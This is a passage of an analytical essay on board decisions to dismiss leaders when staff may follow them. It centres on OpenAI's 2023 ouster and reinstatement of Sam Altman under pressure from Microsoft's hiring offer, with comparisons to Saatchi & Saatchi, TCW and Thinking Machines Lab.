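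Drexel's staff moved to County NatWest with dozens of colleagues and still failed. County NatWest was trying to break into a market rather than add to a strong business, and that may have mattered more than how many colleagues came. *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* (Groysberg and Lee, 2009) reports that stars hired to start new activities did worse in both the short and long term. A dismissed leader who sets up a new division at a rival would be in a similar position.

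People maintain their performance better after a move when it depends less on relationships inside their old firm. Groysberg writes in IESE Insight's *Transferable skills?* that female stars often did as well after a move as before. He thinks they had learned to rely on their own abilities because men dominated the networks inside their old firms. They also checked more carefully whether a new employer would suit them.

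Rivals also have reason to be wary of hiring an experienced chief executive. Hamori and Koyuncu (2015) studied the chief executives of S&P 500 companies in 2005 in *Experience Matters?*. Companies whose chief executive had already run another firm performed worse after the appointment than companies with a first-time chief executive. The gap was significant for those who had moved directly from another chief executive job, and for those whose previous company was in a related industry or of similar size.

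Hamori and Koyuncu suggest that experienced chief executives repeat what worked in their last job, even where it no longer fits. Another possible explanation is that struggling companies prefer experienced leaders and then go on struggling. They controlled for each company's earlier performance and whether the new leader was an outsider, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

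Companies rarely hire one another's chief executives. Jenter and Cziraki found that more than 80 per cent of new chief executives were current or former employees or board members of the company, and that firms hired away another firm's chief executive in only 3 per cent of cases. Hamori and Koyuncu cite earlier research which found that leaders with poor records either got no new job or usually took over a company about a tenth as large. A leader dismissed for bad results may therefore have a much weaker outside option than one who fell out with the board while the company was doing well.

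### What the old company loses and what the rival gains

A rival may hire a team even if the move makes the team less productive. Suppose a team is worth 40 a year to its company, after pay. At a rival it performs worse and is worth only 32, and the rival spends 10 on higher pay and on settling it in. The rival gains 22, so it makes the hire, although the old company loses 40.

The old company could in principle outbid the rival, since the team is worth more where it is, but staff who want their leader back may refuse the money. The team may also be worth less than 40 to the company without its leader, in which case the board would pay less to keep it.

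The old company can lose more than the team's own work. *Chief Executive* warns that other competitors may use a group departure to approach the remaining staff and customers, and that potential recruits may wonder why so many people left. The old company loses a customer who goes to a third company, even though the rival that hired the team gains nothing.

Poor portability therefore gives a board only limited protection, because most of the damage comes from losing the team, however it performs elsewhere. In the earlier example, an exodus caused a loss of 60, of which 20 came from strengthening a competitor, and the board could accept a risk of exodus of up to about 17 per cent. If the team were only half as useful to the competitor, the loss would fall to 50 and the limit would rise only to 20 per cent.

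In Chen and colleagues' model, by contrast, the hiring firm gains more on average than the old firm loses. In their numerical example, the hiring firm is five times as productive, so a worker who produces 0.8 at the old firm produces 4 at the new one. The hiring firm can therefore pay everyone involved and still profit. *Managerial Poaching and Talent Reallocation* (Jungbauer, Scur and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, concludes that firms poach fewer managers than would be best for the economy.

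That result depends on how much better the new employer is. In the Brazilian data, hiring firms paid only about 2 per cent more than the firms they hired from, after allowing for differences between workers. Pay is a rough measure of productivity, but the gap is far from fivefold. The model also leaves out the value of people being used to working together, which the old company loses when half a team leaves. A rival is most likely to gain more than the old company loses if the rival has resources the team lacked, such as far more computer chips for AI researchers.

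### Hiring an AI start-up's team and licensing its technology

In 2024, large technology companies began hiring the leaders and researchers of AI start-ups and paying to license the start-ups' technology, instead of buying the companies. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and switched to selling AI to businesses.

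Google made a similar deal in August 2024 with Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion, and the founders went to work there. Character.AI kept its product and most of its staff, but it later went bankrupt and in December 2026 agreed to sell what remained to a little-known company (Dent, 2026, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*). Losing its founders may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company also faced lawsuits from parents who said its chatbots had harmed their children.

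The sums have since grown. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced a $17 billion deal with the chip designer Groq in December 2025, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia hired several Groq executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross, and received a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, so Groq could keep using the technology and license it to others. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay the AI company Poolside $6 billion to license its model-building software and hire 109 of its staff, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*. That is about $55 million per person hired, though the price also covers the software licence.

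Companies usually have to report a large merger to the competition authorities, who can try to block it. Licensing a company's technology and hiring its staff look like two ordinary transactions instead. The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure for the Groq deal to avoid a review. The department could seek a fine, but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. According to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026), the case may be hard to prove because antitrust cases generally depend on whether control of a company has changed hands. Groq still exists and controls its technology, though without its founder it may no longer be able to compete as it did.

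Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that hiring Inflection's team and licensing its technology together amounted to a merger it could review. It cleared the deal because it saw no serious threat to competition. If other regulators take the same view, a rival that wants both a team and a licence may have to wait for approval, and staff may be less willing to resign while they wait.

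These prices overstate what a dismissed leader could offer a rival, because the start-ups agreed to the deals and granted the licences, which a dismissed leader has no power to do. A rival that hired the same people against the board's wishes would get their skills but would have to rebuild the technology without using the company's trade secrets.

A board that expects to lose its team anyway can recover some of the loss by licensing the company's technology to the rival that hires them. Suppose the team would be worth 50 to the rival without the technology and 80 with it. The licence adds 30, and if the company and the rival split that equally, each gets 15. If losing the team would have cost the company 40, the licence would reduce that loss to 25, provided it did not make the rival a much more dangerous competitor.

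## Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023

When Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023, it was already OpenAI's largest investor, supplied its computers and had a licence to its technology. Three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, almost the entire staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. A day later, the board agreed to take him back.

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He sued the company, Altman and Microsoft, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission. GeekWire examined more than 200 documents from the case, and most of the main participants testified at a trial in Oakland in spring 2026, some on video.

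### From the dismissal to the return

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its six directors, had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he waited until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. The three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, then asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

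On Thursday 16 November, these four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). At noon on Friday, they told Altman and published a blog post saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman testified that he warned them the post would cause chaos, and that they said it was too late to stop it (Lopatto, 2026).

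Murati had called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman he was dismissed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat the same day and resigned that night. The head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few other researchers also resigned that night. In an email that weekend, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

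On Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". By the evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could then fund the subsidiary and support Altman "in whatever way is needed".

The directors were looking for their own alternative. Over the weekend, they spoke to the leaders of Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI executives, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was unhappy with the idea. He recalled that the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. According to Field and Lopatto (2026), Toner testified that she thought the merger was "an option worth considering" among several difficult ones.

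Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Late that night, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. In the same message, he said that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*).

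The staff sent their letter to the board on Monday. In an early count, Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported that more than 500 of about 770 employees had signed. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 had signed (97 per cent), according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, although he had voted for the dismissal.

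The letter's signers wrote that OpenAI's executives had already suggested that the directors resign and put in place "a qualified board", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They added that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's new subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were positions for everyone. That went further than Nadella's announcement, which mentioned only unnamed colleagues.

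According to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the signers would leave "imminently" unless all the directors resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. They also wanted two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Will Hurd, a former congressman.

On Tuesday, Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith. Nadella objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon. He later testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI, GeekWire reported. Smith thought it "too risky" to let Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, decide Altman's future, but Altman was willing to accept him. That night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.

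The staff did not get everything they had demanded. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat, and the new board would investigate the dismissal.

### Why the offer was credible

Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to join Microsoft's competitors. These preferences made the offer credible, because once staff started leaving, Microsoft would do better by hiring them than by letting them go elsewhere.

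Microsoft could also afford to hire them. According to GeekWire, it estimated that hiring the whole team, matching their pay and replacing their unvested shares would cost about $25 billion. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had offered to pay up to $29 billion (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). The figures may differ because the first was an estimate and the second a limit. Split equally among 770 people, $25 billion would be about $32 million each, though senior researchers would presumably have received much more than junior staff.

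A new AI laboratory also needs enormous computing power. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team* that Microsoft would buy more than 400,000 AI processors in the following year. It also reported that Microsoft had full legal rights to the *model weights* of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

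SemiAnalysis was less sure that Microsoft could use the data and code OpenAI had used to train its models. Microsoft stored both in its own data centres, but that did not by itself give it the right to use them. The likely delay to the team's work depended on whether Microsoft had that right and on where the team went.

| Where the team might go | What it would have | SemiAnalysis's estimate of the delay |
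|---|---|---|
| A new start-up | Too little computing power, and no rights to GPT-4 | More than a year |
| Microsoft, without OpenAI's training data and code | Computing power and the weights of GPT-4 | Four to six months |
| Microsoft, with the training data and code | Nearly everything it had used at OpenAI | Almost none |

SemiAnalysis made these estimates quickly, when it believed the team had already moved. They cover the time to rebuild technology but not the time a large team needs to settle into a new company. Research on hired teams by Groysberg and his co-authors suggests that settling in can go badly even when a team has plenty of money. However, the move might have helped the plan to design chips. SemiAnalysis thought this plan was effectively dead at OpenAI without Altman and a few other people, but that the team could carry it out sooner and more easily inside Microsoft.

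Microsoft could also have hurt what remained of OpenAI by supplying it with less computing power. Most of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI took the form of computing credits, and SemiAnalysis believed that Microsoft had planned to supply more computing power than its contracts required. It could have given the extra capacity to Altman's new team instead. An ordinary competitor that hires a company's staff can't usually reduce the company's supplies as well.

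Altman could take up the offer at once, and he later wrote that he had decided on Sunday evening to join Microsoft. In the Oslo bargaining experiments, players got little from an outside option they had to wait to use. If Altman had needed to raise money for a start-up, the board might have had weeks to win staff over to a new chief executive, but Microsoft's offer let staff leave within days.

### How the offer changed the directors' calculation

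Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She said the offer made the staff's threat to leave together significantly more credible. It also gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back, because the company might otherwise fall apart.

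In the dismissal inequality, G > p × C, a more credible threat raises p, the chance of an exodus. Microsoft's offer may also have raised C, the harm an exodus would do. OpenAI's directors were responsible for developing AI for the benefit of humanity, not for making money for shareholders. The staff's work might have slowed or stopped if they had scattered, but by moving together to Microsoft they could have continued much the same work at a company the nonprofit had no power to oversee.

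If the directors began with the figures from the earlier example (a gain of 10 from the dismissal, a loss of 40 if staff left and a 20 per cent chance of an exodus), they would dismiss Altman, because the expected loss of 8 would be smaller than the gain. If Microsoft's offer then raised the chance of an exodus to 60 per cent and the loss to 60, the expected loss would be 36, and they would do better to take him back.

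The same reasoning may help explain a remark by Toner that angered the staff. Sutskever recalled executives warning the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. A director could reasonably think so if she believed that no OpenAI was better than one nobody could oversee. But this argument is much weaker if the same people would do the same work at Microsoft.

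For a time, the directors seemed willing to lose the staff. Between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". She wanted Altman back by then, so she may have exaggerated. But the directors held out through Monday, even though Nadella had announced his offer and 747 employees had signed the letter.

### What Nadella wanted

Nadella testified that he offered the jobs because OpenAI's employees were already planning to leave in large numbers. He "wanted to hang on to the band" and keep Altman and Brockman from founding another AI company or joining Google or Musk's company, xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

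He also said he had wanted to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees". The offer seems a strange way to do that, since employees with a job waiting elsewhere have less reason to accept their board's decisions. But it may have discouraged some from taking the first job a competitor offered. On Monday, Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the team because she feared losing researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Musk.

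Nadella denied that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. McCauley remembered that Nadella had "wanted to restore things to as they had been", as quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Both accounts can be true, because a large investor can make its wishes clear without demanding anything. Fortune reported at the time that Microsoft was said to be working for Altman's return as late as Sunday.

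Altman's messages, if accurate, suggest that Nadella was helping to negotiate Altman's return while offering him somewhere else to go. In the same exchange with Murati, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to an arrangement. He said that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it would not work and that they needed to prepare for "plan b", probably the Microsoft subsidiary.

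Nadella pointed out that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views on new directors, and that the board could have ignored those views. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no formal power to choose its members, but its money and job offers gave it influence over the choice. Altman asked Microsoft's executives whether they could "live with" the proposed board while most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to join Microsoft.

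### Other reasons the board gave way

OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Altman back even if they never intended to join Microsoft. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI was about to let staff sell their stakes at a valuation of more than $80 billion. Key employees held stakes worth at least $10 million, and SemiAnalysis thought the dismissal had ended their chance to sell. Microsoft's estimate covered unvested shares, but vested shares would lose value if OpenAI collapsed. Many employees could therefore have preferred a restored OpenAI to a well-paid job at Microsoft.

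The directors had also given staff little reason to accept their decision. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's later testimony that they had acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. But the board's blog post in 2023 gave no examples, and Nadella said he couldn't get clear answers from the directors. They had not asked Altman or Brockman for their side, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor.

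Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. If the other directors thought the same, the board had already badly underestimated the chance of an exodus when Microsoft made its offer.

Murati, the board's first choice of successor, also turned against the decision, and her name was at the top of the letter. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and the directors hoped she would help staff accept the change. Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and showed no interest in telling her team about her own part in it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Her public support might have made the new leadership look more stable.

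Sutskever's change of sides left only three directors to defend the decision. According to Piedmont Exedra, he testified that he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", meaning a last desperate attempt. OpenAI's venture capital investors also supported the staff's demands.

It is also unclear how many people would have left. Some of the staff were plainly serious, since Brockman, Pachocki and others resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. But others may have signed the letter without meaning to go, because they expected Altman to return. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft to hire hundreds of OpenAI's technical staff, which would have been a disaster for OpenAI but is fewer than the 747 who signed.

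### Whether the board would have held out without the offer

Employees were already revolting and threatening to resign before Microsoft made its offer, and Nadella gave those threats as his reason for making it. Toner's testimony also implies that the threats were somewhat credible before the offer, since she said Microsoft's involvement made them more credible.

The offer probably did more to shorten the time the board had to act. Without it, the directors could have hoped that tempers would cool and that Shear would persuade some people to stay while Altman looked for investors and computers. The offer also gave each employee less reason to worry about leaving while others stayed, as in the earlier example of a guaranteed job at a rival. By Tuesday, the board risked losing all of the company's staff if it delayed further.

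The board might have reinstated Altman even without Microsoft's offer. Sutskever had changed sides, Murati had refused to support the dismissal, and other companies were eager to recruit OpenAI's researchers. A slower loss of staff to several competitors could also have ruined the company. But without the offer, Altman might have had to accept a less favourable deal, such as a board that kept more of the old directors. The offer may therefore have affected the terms of his return more than the decision to take him back.

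The main witnesses had reasons to describe Microsoft's role as they did. Toner had helped make a decision that failed within days, and it was more comfortable to attribute that failure to pressure from Microsoft than to her own board's mistakes. Nadella was defending Microsoft against Musk's claim that it had helped OpenAI's leaders betray the mission, so he had reason to play down his influence.

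Messages from the time are more reliable than memories two years later, but the court record contains only some of them. GeekWire notes that it examined documents that Musk's side had selected to support his case. A law firm also investigated the dismissal and interviewed Sutskever. In a pretrial order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) barred the defence from telling the jury that OpenAI had relied on an independent investigation, because that would have required a "mini-trial" about how the firm had carried it out.

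Toner's account is the best direct evidence that Microsoft's offer influenced the directors. It can't show what they would have done without the offer, because the offer, the letter and the loss of Sutskever's support all came within about a day.

### What Microsoft could have promised beforehand

OpenAI could have tried to prevent such an offer years earlier, when it was negotiating Microsoft's investment. For example, it could have asked Microsoft to promise not to hire a dismissed chief executive, or any other OpenAI employee, for a year after the dismissal.

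Such a promise would have protected the board only against Microsoft. Suppose it cut the chance of an exodus from 60 to 30 per cent, but raised the loss if one happened from 60 to 70, because anyone who left would go to a competitor that owed OpenAI nothing. The expected loss would fall from 36 to 21, which is still more than the 10 that the directors hoped to gain from a new leader.

American competition law is one obstacle to an agreement that would stop a partner from hiring a company's staff. Companies that recruit the same kinds of workers are competitors in the labour market, even if they are partners elsewhere. An agreement between them not to hire each other's staff is illegal if it isn't reasonably necessary to a legitimate collaboration, and since 2016 the Justice Department has treated such agreements as possible crimes. In 2010, it accused Apple, Google and four other technology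 companies of agreeing not to approach one another's employees. The companies settled, and several later paid hundreds of millions of dollars in total to workers who sued.

Courts are more tolerant of a promise not to solicit another company's employees when it is a reasonable part of a wider partnership. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled on an agreement between AMN and Aya, the two healthcare staffing companies in the California case on recruiters' promises. AMN had passed some of its work to Aya, and Aya had promised not to solicit AMN's employees. The court upheld the promise because AMN needed some protection against losing staff to a company it was working with.

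OpenAI could have made a similar argument. Microsoft had the right to place 20 of its own employees inside OpenAI, where they could learn which researchers were worth hiring. A promise by Microsoft not to recruit the people they worked with would have been fairly easy to justify. A ban on hiring any of OpenAI's 770 employees, especially one that applied only after a dismissal, would have been harder to defend, because its purpose would have been to strengthen the board's position against its own staff, which has little to do with the companies' joint work.

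California law might also have kept OpenAI from enforcing a promise by Microsoft not to hire its staff. In 2007, in *VL Systems v. Unisen*, a state appeals court refused to enforce a client's promise not to hire a computer consultant's employees. The promise covered all of the consultant's employees, including those who had never worked for that client, and the court left open whether a narrower promise would be valid. In November 2023, OpenAI could still have defended such a promise as a reasonable deal between businesses. The 2024 change to section 16600 has since weakened that argument.

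A narrower promise might have had a better chance. Microsoft could have agreed not to approach OpenAI's staff or announce a general offer for 30 days after a dismissal, while remaining free to hire anyone who applied. The board would have had a month to explain its decision and reassure staff about their pay. A court might still have objected, but the promise would not have stopped employees from taking jobs at Microsoft.

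OpenAI's contract with Microsoft could also have restricted the use of technology and computers instead of hiring. It could have guaranteed OpenAI's supply of computing power whoever led the company, and barred Microsoft from giving OpenAI's model weights, training data or code to a team led by a dismissed chief executive. Employees would have remained free to leave, so section 16600 would have been less of a problem. A court might still have objected if the terms in effect penalized Microsoft for hiring them.

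Microsoft would probably have wanted something in return. Nadella testified that the company was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", and Microsoft had negotiated access to the technology partly to protect itself. SemiAnalysis estimated that losing only the training data and code would have delayed Altman's team by four to six months. If Microsoft also could not have given the team GPT-4's weights, the delay could have been closer to the year or more that a start-up would have faced, although Microsoft would still have had far more computers than a start-up.

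## Three boards that dismissed a leader and did not reverse

OpenAI's board took Sam Altman back within five days, but other companies have dismissed a leader, lost staff or customers, and kept to their decision. The advertising group Saatchi & Saatchi did so in 1994, the fund manager TCW in 2009 and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in 2026. At Thinking Machines, the chief executive rather than the board made the decision, but she too risked colleagues following the person she dismissed.

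### Saatchi & Saatchi, 1994 to 1995

Maurice Saatchi and his brother Charles founded their London agency in 1970 and built it into one of the largest in the world. In the late 1980s, they bought consulting firms and other businesses outside advertising, and the recession that followed left the group with heavy debts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Co-Founder of Saatchi & Saatchi Ad Agency Scorns New Regime, Quits*. The shares fell from 5,300 pence in 1986 to 154 pence in December 1994, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sacked Saatchi Brothers May Start Own Ad Agency*.

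David Herro, a fund manager in Chicago, led the shareholders who wanted Maurice Saatchi out as chairman. They particularly disliked a plan to give him share options worth about £5 million. Tom Russell, one of the group's directors, said that 80 per cent of institutional shareholders wanted Saatchi to go (Hosking and Hellier, *Saatchi*, 1995). The board dismissed Saatchi on 16 December and offered him a lesser post, which he turned down on 3 January.

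In a letter to staff, Saatchi complained that shareholders had threatened the directors with an extraordinary general meeting and so taken over the company without bidding for it. The directors risked losing their seats at such a meeting if they kept him, whatever they thought he might do if they dismissed him.

The board was poorly prepared for the resignations that followed. Jeremy Sinclair, the chief creative director, had become acting chairman, but he and two other senior executives resigned on 9 January to join Saatchi. Four more executives resigned two days later. Their accounts included Gillette, British Telecom and the National Lottery, according to *Saatchi shares set for battering* (Shepherd, 1995). Charles Scott, the group's chief executive, took over as acting chairman, and the advertising agency promoted two of its own people to run it jointly.

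British Airways and Mirror Group, a newspaper publisher, withdrew their accounts on the evening of 11 January. The Media Leader's *BA & MGN Move Out Of Saatchi* put the two accounts at around £120 million and reported that Dixons, an electrical retailer with a £40 million account, looked likely to follow. Such figures usually include all of a client's advertising spending, most of which goes to newspapers and broadcasters, so the agency's own income from the accounts would have been much smaller. In December, The Christian Science Monitor had reported that British Airways, Mirror Group and the confectionery maker Mars together provided about 8 per cent of the Saatchi group's revenue.

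Russell said the group made little money on the accounts it was losing and, as far as he knew, lost money on British Airways. He had reason to play down the damage, but Scott had also predicted in December that losing the three clients would make only a marginal difference.

Investors were less calm, and the shares fell from 107.5 pence at the close on 11 January to 97 pence the next morning, 37 per cent below their December level. That is a very large fall for the loss of a few unprofitable accounts. Investors may have doubted Russell's figures or expected more clients to leave. They also had to consider a Stock Exchange investigation into whether people had traded on inside information before the company announced the first resignations.

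The leavers' contracts limited their work for new agencies and barred them from poaching clients, which gave the group a stronger legal position under English law than a Californian company would have had. The group accused the brothers of conspiracy and threatened to sue, but dropped the matter in May 1995, before any trial. Kay (1995) reported in *Cordiant faces split* that, in return, the brothers agreed not to call their agency "New Saatchi" and not to recruit any more staff or clients until the following year. They had already won British Airways and Mars and hired several key executives.

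The old group renamed itself Cordiant. Its pre-tax profit had risen from £19.2 million to £32.4 million in 1994, but it earned nearly all of that before the dismissal, so the figure is a poor measure of what the departures cost. By June, managers at its public relations business and at a direct-marketing business in Chicago were reportedly discussing whether to buy their companies out of the group. The brothers' agency, which became M&C Saatchi, had started with no international offices, and Maurice Saatchi had paid the start-up costs himself.

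Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales used the case in 2000 to argue that the shareholders owned less than they thought, because part of the company's value lay in people who could leave and in clients who preferred those people. Lambrecht and Pawlina (2009), in *Capital Structure, Liquidity and Transferable Human Capital in Competitive Equilibrium*, call the case a "stark illustration" of how important human capital has become to companies. They write that shareholders voted down a generous pay package and the chairman left with several executives, but newspapers at the time reported that shareholders put pressure on the directors, who then dismissed him.

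The case supports a limited version of Rajan and Zingales' argument. Owning the agency that made British Airways' advertisements did not let the shareholders keep the airline as a client. But they still owned Bates, a second worldwide agency network, and most of the group's revenue came from clients other than the three the brothers were most likely to win.

### TCW and Jeffrey Gundlach, 2009 to 2011

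Jeffrey Gundlach had worked for 24 years at TCW, a Los Angeles fund manager owned by the French bank Société Générale. He specialised in bonds and managed more than 60 per cent of TCW's assets. TCW fired him in December 2009, and the two sides later gave a jury very different reasons for the dismissal.

TCW argued that Gundlach had spent 2009 secretly planning to leave with his whole team. Marc Stern, TCW's chief executive, testified that he became suspicious in September and had the company's lawyer monitor the team's emails. He said the monitoring showed that Gundlach's people were downloading TCW's information and looking for office space, Bloomberg reported. TCW's lawyer told the jury that Gundlach's plan would probably have destroyed the company if he had carried it out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury renders split decision in TCW-Jeffrey Gundlach case*.

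Gundlach argued that TCW wanted somebody cheaper. He had negotiated for his group to receive 60 per cent of the performance fees on funds that invested in mortgage-backed securities, leaving TCW with 40 per cent. The prices of those securities had collapsed with the American housing market, but the funds then did much better than expected. His lawyers said that Stern had started looking for a replacement in June, and they showed jurors notes from an August meeting at which TCW's executives had discussed firing Gundlach.

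Gundlach tried to use his importance to the company to keep his job. At a meeting where he expected Stern to dismiss him, he warned, "If you fire me, you're going to blow up the firm", according to aiCIO's *Jury Awards Gundlach $66.7 Million in Bitter Fight With TCW* (2011). He also offered about $350 million for 51 per cent of TCW. He later said he had planned his own firm as a backup because he feared dismissal. If both sides' accounts are partly true, each was preparing for a split because it saw the other doing the same.

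On the day TCW fired Gundlach, it acquired Metropolitan West Asset Management, another bond manager, to take over the money he had managed. Even so, more than half of TCW's bond professionals joined DoubleLine Capital, which Gundlach started within weeks, and clients withdrew billions of dollars from TCW.

TCW sued in January 2010 and eventually sought as much as $566 million. Gundlach countersued for about $500 million. After a six-week trial in September 2011, the jury agreed with most of TCW's accusations but awarded it no damages.

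| Question for the jury | Answer | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Did Gundlach breach his fiduciary duty to TCW? | Yes | None |
| Did he interfere with TCW's relations with its clients? | Yes | None |
| Did his side take TCW's trade secrets? | Yes, but not wilfully and maliciously | For the judge to decide |
| Did TCW owe his side unpaid wages? | Yes | $66.7 million for Gundlach and three colleagues |

Kristy Hanson, a juror, said that TCW's loss of client money was "self-inflicted" because TCW had chosen to dismiss Gundlach. Some jurors also thought that TCW would have fired him whatever it had discovered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TCW vs. Gundlach trial*. If an officer resigns and takes a team to a competitor, as Judson Glen did at Bancroft-Whitney, the company can blame the officer for the departures. But a board that dismisses the officer first may find it harder to recover its losses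 in court, because a jury may decide that clients and staff left because of the dismissal.

TCW's trade secret claim was more promising. TCW's expert argued that DoubleLine owed it $81.7 million in royalties because TCW's portfolio management systems would have let the new firm avoid start-up risks and delays (Los Angeles Times, *DoubleLine owes TCW $81.7 million in royalties, witness says*). Gundlach denied that DoubleLine had used the systems. The two sides settled at the end of 2011 without disclosing the terms.

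Both firms survived. At the time of the verdict, TCW managed about $120 billion, and DoubleLine had attracted $16 billion in less than two years. TCW's total included the money Metropolitan West had brought, so it is not evidence that TCW had kept most of its old clients. Gundlach's own performance seems to have held up well after the move. His main fund at DoubleLine had gained 11.7 per cent over the previous year and beaten 99 per cent of similar funds, including his old fund at TCW. That is only one year's return, but it fits the finding that star analysts' performance suffers less when colleagues move with them.

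### Buying a replacement team in advance

TCW's purchase of Metropolitan West reduced the harm that Gundlach's team could do by leaving, which is C in the dismissal inequality, G > p × C. The purchase may also have raised p, the chance that the team would leave, because bond managers who saw another firm arrive to do their work had less reason to stay.

Suppose a new leader would bring a gain of 10, but dismissing the current leader carries a 50 per cent chance of an exodus that would cause a loss of 40. The expected loss is 20, so the board should keep the current leader. If the board first buys a replacement team, an exodus might cause a loss of only 12. Even if the chance of an exodus rises to 75 per cent, the expected loss is then 9, and dismissal is worthwhile by 1. But if the board overpays for the team by 2, this net gain becomes a net loss of 1, and the board would do better not to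 buy the team.

Buying a whole firm has an advantage over recruiting people one at a time. The firm brings clients and earnings that cover much of the price, and its staff can keep working with the colleagues and systems they know. A newly recruited manager might need months to build a team, but clients can withdraw money from a bond fund in days.

The board also has to keep the purchase secret until it dismisses the leader. A leader who learns of it can resign first and recruit the team while the board is still negotiating. OpenAI's directors approached Anthropic only after dismissing Altman, which left them little time to arrange a merger.

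This approach works best where several firms do much the same work and one of them is for sale. TCW could find another company that managed bonds. A board that employs one of the few teams able to build the most advanced AI models would have far fewer firms to choose from, and a competition authority might review the purchase.

### Thinking Machines Lab, 2026

Mira Murati, whose name came first on the letter from OpenAI's staff in 2023, left the company in late 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab. She took 20 colleagues with her, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. In July 2025, the start-up raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion. By January 2026, it was seeking more money at a valuation of $50 billion.

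On Wednesday 14 January, Murati told a staff meeting that she had fired Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. The Information, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that she gave poor performance and speaking with competitors as her reasons. Other reports said she had also accused him of "unethical conduct". A person familiar with the company told Wired that Zoph was accused of sharing confidential information with rivals, according to Finviz.

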